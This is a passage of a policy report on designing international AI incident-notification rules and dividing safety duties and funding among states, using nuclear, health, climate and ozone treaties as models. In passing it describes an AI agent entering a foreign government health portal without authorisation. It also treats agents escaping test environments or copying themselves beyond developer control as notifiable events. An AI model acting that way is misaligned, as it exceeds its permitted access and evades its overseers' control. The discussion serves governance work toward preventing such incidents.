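Major nuclear accidents are rare, so there is little evidence of how well states comply with the duty to notify. Japan reported to the agency from the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011, though other governments found the early information thin. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The agency asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Scientists traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The concentrations over Europe were too low to hurt anyone, so even if the scientists were right,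 Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance and therefore required no notice. An AI developer could make a similar argument about the Medicare portal.

### The 24-hour rule for disease

The International Health Regulations have a better trigger for notification. A government assesses an unusual health event by asking whether its impact is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing its assessment, for which the regulations allow up to 48 hours in urgent cases. A few diseases, such as smallpox, are always notifiable.

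The regulations contain no general exemption for state secrets or trade secrets. They also let the WHO ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government will not cooperate and the danger justifies it, the WHO may share what it knows with other states.

Governments have missed these deadlines when it mattered. The WHO first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the local health commission's website. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. Governments have also had reason to regret reporting promptly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it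 for good science. An AI rule would create the same problem if an honest report led to a ban on the developer's products.

### How late the Medicare warning was

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal. The company discovered the breach sometime in August, so it waited between 10 and 40 days before sending the email.

Even 10 days is very late by the standards of the health regulations, and it is hard to reconcile with "forthwith" in the nuclear convention or "without delay" in the 2001 articles. Of the periods in these texts, OpenAI would have met only the six months for consultation, which is meant for plans, not emergencies. None of these rules bound OpenAI, because they apply to states and to other kinds of danger, but they indicate what governments consider reasonable when something has gone wrong.

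Shorter deadlines would have fixed only part of the delay. All of these deadlines run from when somebody learns of the incident, and OpenAI did not know for at least 43 days. Even under a 24-hour rule, Australia would have heard in August at the earliest. It could have heard in June only if OpenAI had monitored its agents while they ran, which is a matter of due diligence. Without a duty to monitor, a duty to notify would reward companies for monitoring less.

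### Drafting a rule for AI

A drafter could start with the four health questions, since they let officials decide quickly on incomplete facts. For AI they might be:

- Could the event have seriously harmed people or an essential service?
- Did the developer fail to expect it?
- Did it reach another state, or could it easily have done so?
- Could other developers' models do the same thing?

Two yes answers would trigger a notice. The Medicare breach would qualify because the developer did not expect it and it reached another country, even though the harm was minor. The specimen clause recognises only the risk of severe harm, but the notice requirement deliberately covers minor incidents too, because on the first day nobody can tell a minor intrusion from the start of a severe one.

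The test would also cover some trivial events, such as an agent unexpectedly scraping a foreign website against its terms of use. Officials who receive hundreds of such notices would stop reading them. The rule should therefore cover only access that the owner of the accessed system had not authorised or that bypassed a security control, and the first notice should fit on one page.

Some events should always be notifiable, as smallpox is. One is the theft of a frontier model's weights, because the thief can run the model without its safeguards and no government can recall the stolen copy. Another is an AI agent copying itself to servers outside the developer's control.

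Near misses are events that only luck or a final safeguard kept from becoming notifiable, such as when an AI agent escapes its test environment but a firewall stops it at the next step. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of such events, and the regulator generally waives penalties for a pilot's unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. AI companies would need a similar assurance before they voluntarily reported their own near misses.

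Capability findings come before anything has gone wrong. Notice should be due when a test first shows that a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a hardened network without help or guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

| Event | Who tells whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a system in another state without authorisation | The developer tells its government and the system's operator; the government tells the affected state | 24 hours for the developer, then 24 hours for the government |
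| Theft of a frontier model's weights, or an agent running beyond the developer's control | The developer tells its government, which tells every participating state | The same |
| Near miss | The developer tells its government, which tells a shared international office; the office circulates the lesson without the company's name | 15 days |
| A test first shows an ability to cause severe harm | The developer or testing institute tells its government, which tells every participating state | 7 days after the result is confirmed, and always before release |
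| Follow-up to an incident | The same people by the same route | Every 72 hours until it ends, with a full account after 30 days |

The developer's reporting deadline should run from when it has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. If it ran from confirmation, a company could delay its report by putting off confirming. Each government would name one office that can be reached day and night, as parties to the nuclear convention do. The developer should also contact the victim directly, because a hospital with an intruder in its network cannot wait for two foreign ministries to pass on the warning.

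Six months of consultation would be far too long for AI, since developers release new models much more often than that. A shorter window could fit into existing procedures. Other states could question the US government about a dangerous finding during its early access to a model under the June 2026 executive order. They would have no veto, just as Spain had none over France's plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux.

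The shared office would need the WHO's power to ask governments about rumours. A journalist or an employee may know of an incident that a developer has hidden, and a government that had to answer within 24 hours would at least have to ask the company. The rule should also say that giving notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. Otherwise, a government's lawyers would want to clear every notice, and the government would miss the 24-hour deadline.

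### What exists already

The United States and China have come closest to an incident procedure of this sort, at least on paper. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of it. The two governments had agreed by the end of that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which describe a "bilateral communication channel" in nearly the same words, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and China's State Council to "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

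Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), linked the planned hotline to risks such as agents that have escaped control, which is the best public hint of what would trigger its use. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It reported Bessent as saying that either side *should be able to* send a prompt warning, which would allow a government to give a warning but not require it to.

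Hotlines between the United States and China have gone unanswered before. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused. The AI channel also doesn't notify other countries, so Barbados and Australia, for example, would not learn of an incident from it.

Bessent described a wider exchange in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries' dialogue is also meant to include sharing testing methods. If officials compare how they test models before release, that will be a first step toward sharing the capability findings in the table, which the September announcements did not mention.

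The UN's scientific panel serves every state, but its mandate is to assess existing research, and it cannot require companies or governments to give it information. Because it publishes for the whole world, it is poorly suited to receiving confidential warnings. It could usefully study near misses once another office had removed the names.

National AI institutes are better placed to handle technical findings, because they employ people who can understand a test result and already know their counterparts abroad. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, and its members have since tested models together. But the network began as a forum for technical cooperation, without any duty to report incidents, and China was not among the founders.

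Domestic laws contain the only firm deadlines for AI developers to report incidents. California's act gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's act will allow 72 hours. The European code of practice sets deadlines ranging from 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. China's cybersecurity rules set the shortest deadline, giving operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident on their own networks, but they were not written to cover harm that a company's model does to other networks.

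These reports mostly stay in the country where they are filed. California's act lets officials pass them to the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign authorities. A developer could therefore report on time to California without anyone telling the country whose systems its agent had entered. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) also finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois require a report but do not say what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. If OpenAI had deleted the records of its old training runs, Australia might never have known about the Medicare breach. An international rule should therefore require developers to keep their agents' logs for a fixed period, perhaps two years.

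The framework that Guterres called for at Bridgetown is the only proposal that would include every state. According to Xinhua, he said that more openness about "serious incidents and near misses" would let countries learn from one another. The framework would also include common testing, independent evaluation, basic transparency requirements and support for countries in applying the rules, according to allAfrica. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The day after his Bridgetown remarks, Guterres told the Security Council that states also need common methods to "evaluate and verify" risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

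A year is short but not unrealistic. States wrote the nuclear accident convention in five months, though they had just lived through Chernobyl and the subject was narrow. The last full revision of the health regulations took ten years. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments. Independent evaluation is the hardest item on Guterres's list, because it would mean letting outsiders examine American and Chinese models. Both governments would have to concede much less to accept a notification rule with a small office to run it, so with only a year, negotiators should probably begin there.

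### What states will not want to share

The objection about trade secrets is the easiest to answer. A company can tell other governments that its model broke into a hardened network without revealing how it trained the model. The UK AI Security Institute did roughly this when it published success rates and costs for two OpenAI models. The law already allows such omissions, as the 2001 articles do for industrial secrets. In a second case about the nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, Ireland demanded the passages on sales and production that Britain had cut from two reports. A tribunal held in 2003 that the environmental treaty Ireland relied on did not entitle it to them.

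Sharing the finding without the method also avoids most of the danger from attackers. A notice that explained exactly how an agent got into a government server would show the next intruder how to do it, but the server's owner needs those details to fix the flaw. Software companies handle this by giving the details to whoever can fix the flaw and publishing them only after a delay, often 90 days. For AI, the affected operator would get the method, and other states would get a warning that the method exists. Even the warning carries a risk, because a rival that learns a capability is possible may work harder to build it.

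State secrets are more difficult because sometimes the finding is itself secret. If an intelligence agency discovered that a model could defeat a certain kind of encryption, it would not want to disclose even that, and no government would report an intrusion it had ordered. The leading AI states would immediately reject a rule that required such disclosures, so the duty to notify will need an exception for military and intelligence work, like the one for weapons in the nuclear convention. The exception should be narrow. Private developers should still have to report accidents even if they also have defence contracts, since otherwise most of the large American companies could claim to be exempt.

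Distrust is an obstacle to cooperation, and selective sharing makes it worse because a finding shared without its method cannot be checked. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese model had failed a dangerous-capability test, American officials might suspect that it had passed and have no way to find out. Bessent said in November that neither country should have illusions about their differences. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but was reluctant to add guardrails that might lose the United States its lead. The two governments could build some confidence by running the same test on a model with public weights and comparing their results, since neither would have to reveal a model of its own.

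A state needs less trust to act on an incident notice than on a capability finding, because it can look for the intruder in its own systems. The sender also has a selfish reason to be honest. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington kept quiet, Beijing might conclude that the United States was attacking it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now, and they reached the agreement without first declaring nuclear weapons a common concern of humankind.

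## Dividing duties between AI-leading and other states

A 24-hour reporting rule would cost the US government little, but Barbados would have to hire people who can recognise an AI agent inside a bank's network and keep one of them on call every night. Climate law deals with such differences through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities: all states share a duty, but how much each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means.

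In the 1992 Rio Declaration, developed countries accept a special responsibility on two grounds: the pressure their societies put on the environment, and the technology and money they command. These grounds can assign responsibility to different states. Switzerland is rich but emits little at home, while India emits a lot in total but has a low income per person.

### From fixed lists to chosen targets

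The 1992 climate convention sorted countries by name. Its first annex listed the industrialised countries, including Russia and other former communist states, which had to adopt policies to limit their emissions. The second listed the 24 countries that then belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, together with the European Community. Members of this second group also had to help pay for action elsewhere. All other countries had lighter duties, such as reporting. The lists have become outdated. South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia are now wealthy but still on neither list, and Turkey did not succeed in getting off the second until 2002.

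The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries only. A few months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty that required cuts from developed countries and nothing comparable from developing ones. The United States never ratified the protocol.

Under the Paris Agreement every party chooses its own target, which lawyers call self-differentiation. The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) explains that the agreement combines two ideas that can conflict. Each new target should reflect a party's "highest possible ambition", which pushes all countries in the same direction, but the agreement also allows for their unequal contributions and circumstances. Developed countries should still lead in cutting emissions. The old division between developed and developing countries survives most clearly in the rules on money, which oblige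 developed countries to provide finance and only encourage others to.

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice placed states along a spectrum. The most developed states are at one end, having emitted heavily since the Industrial Revolution and having the resources for deep cuts. The least developed are at the other end, having emitted very little and having limited means. States that have developed considerably since 1992 are in between, some of which now emit heavily and can do much more about it. The Court named no country, but China fits the description of this middle group. Judge Xue Hanqin, who is Chinese, objected that a spectrum distorts the basic structure of the climate treaties.

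The Global Observatory complains instead that the Court acknowledged historical responsibility but gave it hardly any practical role. When the Court applied the principle, it mainly considered what a state can do with its current means. This makes it harder for poorer countries to claim money as a debt owed by rich countries, and they may have to ask for it as aid.

The opinion gives these countries even less support on AI. The Court said that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities creates no new obligations and serves as a guide for interpreting environmental treaties and custom. It also noted that states have not accepted that the polluter-pays principle applies directly between them unless a treaty provides for it. A government that asked the United States to pay for AI safety under either principle would therefore have no legal claim. It could rely only on due diligence,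 which already requires more of states with greater capacity.

Recognising frontier AI risk as a common concern would not by itself give AI-leading and other states different duties. The climate convention puts the common concern and differentiation in separate paragraphs of its preamble, so states can accept the first without the second. But poorer states could point out that climate negotiators accepted both together, and vote for the label only in return for a similar bargain.

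### The ozone treaty's design

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. With small exemptions, every country had to stop producing and using CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, but developed countries had to do so by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. A developing country qualified for the later date only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year.

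In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added a fund that pays the extra costs developing countries face in complying. Developed countries contribute roughly in proportion to their shares of the UN budget. Donors and recipients have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and when the committee votes, a decision needs a majority in each group. China and India joined the protocol only after other governments had agreed to create the fund.

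The Montreal Protocol has worked much better than the climate treaties, so its design is an obvious one to copy. But negotiators would need a measure for AI as simple as kilograms of CFCs.

### Measuring contribution and means

The number of frontier models that a country's developers produce comes closest to measuring its contribution. The writer Dror Poleg has charted the computing power used to train such models, using data from the research group Epoch AI. In August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. Every other state's contribution is close to zero on this measure. Climate change is very different, because the Court could say that all states contribute to the risk. The measure is also unstable, because there are few frontier models and a single release can noticeably change a small country's share.

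Computing power is easier to track because chips pass through customs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The concentration is growing, with the American share reaching 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a report on the same research by the Taiwanese site Yam News.

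These figures show where the chips are, not who owns or uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips are equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, and its median estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count of chips in China leaves out.

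Counting large data centres could also mislead negotiators. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch's July 2026 survey covered more than 60 of the biggest sites in operation or under construction, and that China had three of the top 60. But together these sites represented only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power.

A measure based on chip production would put Taiwan first. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan is not a UN member, and China claims it, so a treaty that listed Taiwan as a contributor would probably fail before negotiators discussed safety. The measure would also be unfair, because a chip factory has little control over what customers train on its chips. If negotiators counted chip designers instead, the United States would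 come first and China would be far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The choice between headquarters and territory also matters for smaller countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and identify which countries have a position in each. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Companies based in Vietnam hold one, and Vietnamese territory hosts four. They add that neither connection proves that a government controls the activity. A treaty that counted only headquarters would overlook a Gulf state that hosted a huge data centre for an American developer, even though that state could cut off the power.

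National income measures a state's resources rather than its contribution to frontier AI risk. The United States has about a quarter of the world's income and China about a sixth. Japan and Germany also rank high, although their companies build few frontier models. Ranking states by income per person would move China down the list, since its income per person is still only around the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country.

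Different duties should be assigned by different criteria. A state should have a duty to supervise if frontier models are developed on its territory or by companies based there. A state that hosts large amounts of computing power should have to know who is using it. Financial contributions are more fairly based on national income, though states that profit from the activity creating the danger could reasonably pay a supplement.

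### Splitting a billion dollars

Suppose governments agreed to a $1 billion fund for testing, incident response and training in countries without frontier developers. They could divide the cost by each country's share of computing power, using Epoch's figures for chips delivered since 2022, or by its share of the UN's regular budget, which the General Assembly has fixed for 2025 to 2027.

| Payer | By computing share | By UN budget share | Effect of using UN shares |
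|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $720 million (72%) | $220 million (22%) | $500 million less |
| China | $100 million (10%) | $200 million (20%) | $100 million more |
| All other states | $180 million (18%) | $580 million (58%) | $400 million more |

UN budget shares are based mainly on income, with a discount for poorer countries and a cap of 22 percent that only the United States reaches. On that scale, Japan would pay about $69 million, Germany about $57 million and Barbados less than $100,000. Japan and Germany together would pay more than two-thirds of what all the states in the bottom row would pay by computing share.

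China, Japan and most of Europe would be unusual allies in wanting to divide the bill by computing power, while the United States would be almost alone in preferring the UN scale. If the two sides averaged the methods, the United States would pay $470 million, China $150 million and all other states together $380 million.

China's computing share also depends heavily on the measure. If the fund charged for ownership, China would pay about $50 million. An older estimate by Epoch AI gave China 15 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, which would mean $150 million. By number of chips, China has about 18 percent, according to Yam News, so it would pay $180 million. Its chips are less powerful partly because US export controls keep the best ones out. If the fund charged for performance, those controls would therefore reduce China's bill and increase America's.

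A more basic objection to charging for computing power is that most of it is put to harmless use. The same chips are used to answer homework questions and screen for tumours. A country with strict supervision could host many data centres and add less risk than a country with lax supervision and only one. But a poorly allocated charge would do little harm, because a bill of $720 million is too small to make anyone move a data centre abroad.

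The United States might accept the larger bill out of self-interest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a shared benefit that they would provide it even if nobody else paid. American banks, for example, would be safer if attackers could not practise on weaker networks abroad. But other states would then have a reason to contribute nothing, since they would benefit anyway. Even if the United States agreed to a larger share, it might not pay it, since it already has large arrears to the UN.

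### What each group would owe and receive

AI-leading states would owe the most supervision and disclosure, because they host the developers. Blomquist and colleagues warn that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of leading states and developers. The word "common" creates this danger because, if 190 governments share responsibility for a model that one company trains in California, each can blame the others.

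Other states would owe less, but they would still have to investigate attackers on their territory, answer warnings and refuse to shelter developers who are escaping another country's rules.

| Subject | AI-leading states | States without frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Require risk assessment, outside testing and monitoring, including for models in internal use | Bar frontier development until the same minimum rules are in force |
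| Disclosure | Report serious incidents and dangerous test results to all participants | Keep one contact point and report intrusions they discover |
| Testing | Share test methods and lend experts | Test models in local languages and systems, and report faults |
| Money | Pay most of the fund | Pay a token amount and draw on the fund |
| Decisions | Half the votes on the fund's board | The other half |

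The right-hand column lists much of what poorer states already ask for. At the Bridgetown summit, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips, Xinhua reports. Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) adds that by July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI skills and cooperation.

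Older proposals go further. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN's trade and development body, suggests a shared computing facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It also suggests an AI hub modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which helps developing countries obtain climate technology. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that civil society coalitions want a public computing facility with research centres in many countries and one coordinating hub.

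Computing power is of little use without people who can run it. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, warned in The Tribune in September that access would mean little if small islands could not use and sustain the technology (*Bastian*, 2026). A fund that shipped chips to a country with unreliable electricity and no engineers would waste most of its money. Guterres noted in July that a third of humanity is still offline.

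Giving other states a voice in decisions costs less than giving them chips, but rich states may resist it more. UNCTAD found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Attendance has since improved. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Geneva dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. But countries don't make decisions at the dialogue, whereas equal votes on a fund's board, as under the Montreal Protocol, would give these states influence over at least some of the money.

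A common-concern label for frontier AI risk covers only help related to severe risk, such as safety testing and incident response, and any other help is development aid. Negotiators could therefore reserve part of each chip pool for safety testing and pay for only that part from the safety fund.

The two aims conflict somewhat. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety work sometimes requires or produces advanced capabilities, so sharing that work can spread the capabilities. A regional computing pool would be far too small to train a frontier model, but someone could use it to strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Its operator would have to know its users, as a bank does, and keep records of large jobs.

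### Why the climate principle fits badly

Historical responsibility is a much weaker basis for assigning duties in AI than in climate change. The Court's climate opinion cites the finding that about 58 percent of all carbon emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 occurred before 1990. Those emissions still matter because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Epoch's chip figures start in 2022, and most models from that year are now obsolete and no longer dangerous by current standards. Models with published weights are an exception, since copies may remain in use indefinitely.

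Part of the historical argument still holds. UNCTAD points out that the global South supplied many of AI's ingredients, from rare-earth metals to the work of people who filter violent content. It had little say in how companies used them. This supports a claim to share the benefits, but it is a weaker basis for dividing the cost of preventing a cyberattack, because knowing who mined the metals does not help identify who made the model dangerous.

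The Global Observatory's criticism of the climate opinion also applies to AI. Basing AI duties only on present capacity would treat today's inequality as a neutral starting point. A country may have few chips because it is poor, or because the United States would not let it buy them. Poverty is a good reason for help. A country denied chips could fairly argue that it should not have to bear the burden of scarcity that another state imposed, but if it builds frontier models anyway, its duty to supervise them should be the same.

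China's status would be the hardest point in the negotiations. The climate convention and the Montreal Protocol both treat China as a developing country, and it has been a major recipient of the Protocol's fund. In AI, however, it is one of the two leading states. China showed some flexibility on trade in September 2025, when it said it would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, while still calling itself a developing country.

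A treaty could use that flexibility by leaving out the words "developed" and "developing". The duty to supervise would apply to any state whose companies built a model with specified dangerous capabilities, or on whose territory one was built. China would then be bound because of the models its laboratories had built. France or the United Arab Emirates would be bound as soon as it met the same test, without the kind of amendment needed to change the climate convention's lists.

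The most serious problem is that lighter rules in one country could undo strict rules elsewhere. A small country with no emissions limit damages the climate roughly in proportion to its own emissions, but the danger from a small country with no AI safety rules depends on who moves there, and one reckless developer could be enough. There is no well-known case of a frontier developer relocating to avoid strict rules, and the need for power, chips and staff makes a sudden move difficult. But a developer can stay at home and rent computing power abroad. Epoch AI notes that current US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, subject to restrictions on who they are and what they do with it.

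### One minimum, different help

States could follow the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries more time and financial help but held all countries to the same end point. For AI, the shared minimum would cover risk assessment, independent testing, monitoring and the power to stop a model, and it would apply to a developer in Nairobi as it would to one in San Francisco.

This would burden poorer states much less than a uniform rule on emissions would. A poorer country that had to cut its emissions as fast as Germany might have to close power stations it needs. To meet a rule on frontier development, a country with no frontier developers only has to pass a short law and enforce it against any that arrive. It would still need someone who can recognise a large training run, so the fund should pay for that person.

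Giving developing countries later deadlines needs more care than giving them money. The ozone treaty let them increase their use of CFCs for a time, within the limit per person. If an AI treaty gave them ten more years before the minimum applied, it would create a refuge that risky developers might look for, and ten years is a very long time in AI. Later deadlines make sense for a country's own defences, such as a 24-hour contact point or a national testing team, but there should be no grace period for frontier development. A state that was not ready to supervise frontier development would have to prohibit it until it could.

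Some governments will see a common minimum standard as a way for AI-leading states to keep their lead. They have reason to, since a minimum designed around what the largest American companies can afford would shut out a new laboratory in India or Brazil. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls for "interoperability, not uniformity" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). It also asks for room to test rules that suit local conditions and for developing countries to help set safety standards and evaluation methods. Unlike a checklist written in Washington or Beijing, a common minimum would be compatible with these requests if it specified what a developer must show and left each state to decide how its regulators check.

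Trade measures could protect the minimum. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which removes much of the reward for staying out. According to allAfrica, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on accepting the principles in his Paris call for AI security. Mottley wants contracts to make the ability to switch a model off "a condition of the sale". Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, cannot easily impose that on OpenAI, but a group of small states negotiating together might. A trade clause would be harder to agree on than a fund because China has said it opposes coercive measures in the AI supply chain.

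### Who wants differentiation

No government is known to have formally proposed common but differentiated responsibilities for AI safety. Guterres comes closest in substance, because his Bridgetown framework would help every country apply common safety rules. The framework would vary the help that states receive, but he has not said that AI-leading states should accept stricter duties than others. The South Centre wants commitments that have state funding and can be audited, but its statement concentrates on access to infrastructure, skills and money.

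Poorer states may be wary of demanding lighter safety rules for themselves. Doing so would weaken their argument that the United States should have strict ones, and their citizens would bear some of the risk. They would also gain little, because they have no frontier AI industry to exempt.

Open resistance is equally hard to document, because nobody has put a proposal to a vote. The US record on climate suggests that the Senate would reject a treaty that bound American developers but not Chinese ones. President Trump's rejection of any international scheme to govern AI makes even an equal treaty unlikely for now. China would probably oppose being listed with the United States as a payer, though it already presents itself as a provider of AI training to other countries.

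The United States has already used a very different principle to sort other countries for AI purposes, namely how far it trusted their governments. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that set three tiers of access to advanced chips. Close allies could buy them fairly freely, most countries faced limits, and China and other adversaries were largely excluded. A poor country could therefore get fewer chips than a rich ally, and it had no say in where it was placed. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

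## What climate law has achieved under the label

States have called climate change a common concern since 1988, but the label has a poor record if judged by emissions.

### Emissions and warming

The figures for 1992, the year of the climate convention, come from the yearly table in Friedlingstein's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). The figures for 2026 are projections from the next edition, which the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* summarises. The two editions treat cement slightly differently, but this barely affects the comparison.

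| Carbon dioxide, billion tonnes a year | 1992 | 2026 (projected) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels and cement | 22.5 | 38.2 | up about 70% |
| Land use, such as deforestation | 6.0 | 5.1 | down about 15% |
| Total | 28.5 | 43.3 | up about 52% |

More than half of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels and cement since 1750 was emitted after states adopted the convention.

However, average growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed from 1.7 percent a year in the decade before 2016 to 0.3 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Fossil emissions may fall by 0.4 percent this year, although a small rise is possible. Part of the expected fall comes from the war with Iran, which closed the strait of Hormuz and reduced oil use. Progress is also uneven. According to a summary from UNEP, the UN's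 environment agency, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions over the past decade while 124 increased them, and the increases were four times as large as the cuts.

UNEP's annual report also projects that the world will warm to 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if governments deliver their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, gives 2.1°C as the most optimistic case, in which governments also keep their net-zero promises.

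Warming projections were higher before the Paris Agreement, but accounts differ on how much higher. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* puts them at 3 to 3.5°C. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* says the projection under current policies has dropped by about 1°C since 2015, which implies a starting point nearer 3.8°C. The improvement is therefore between 0.2 and 1°C, and it has stopped for now. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected the same 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C under pledges. Rogelj attributes the worsening mainly to policy reversals in the United States.

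The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. The least bad path back to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions 45 percent by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

### From the label to the treaties

The climate convention followed the General Assembly's 1988 resolution by four years, which is quick for a treaty of that scope. It encouraged industrialised countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade, but the language was too loose to count as a binding target. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding targets.

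Kyoto then took more than seven years to enter into force. It needed ratification by 55 states, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, that share could be reached only with Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004. The protocol took effect in February 2005, but its targets applied to the years 2008 to 2012, so no state had a binding limit on its emissions until twenty years after the label was first used. Governments agreed on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but too few ratified it for it to enter into force before 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

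The Paris Agreement followed in December 2015 and took effect within a year. It was faster partly because it required less of its parties. Each party must prepare and submit a target but is not legally bound to meet it. The International Court of Justice narrowed that freedom somewhat in its 2025 climate opinion. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary, the Court said that the content of a target is not entirely up to the party, and that the party must make its best efforts to achieve it.

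The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. It is also leaving the 1992 convention, effective 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). It sent no delegation to the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, for the second year running, and it has halted funding that helped vulnerable countries cope with climate change (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026). American lawmakers and governors attended anyway and promised that their country would rejoin the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026).

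Rejoining the Paris Agreement will be harder for the United States than it was in 2021. Only parties to the convention can be parties to the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still suffice or a new two-thirds vote would be needed. The United States, the world's largest historical emitter, accepted in 1992 that climate change was a common concern of humankind, but that acceptance has not kept it in either treaty.

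### Whether the treaties lowered emissions

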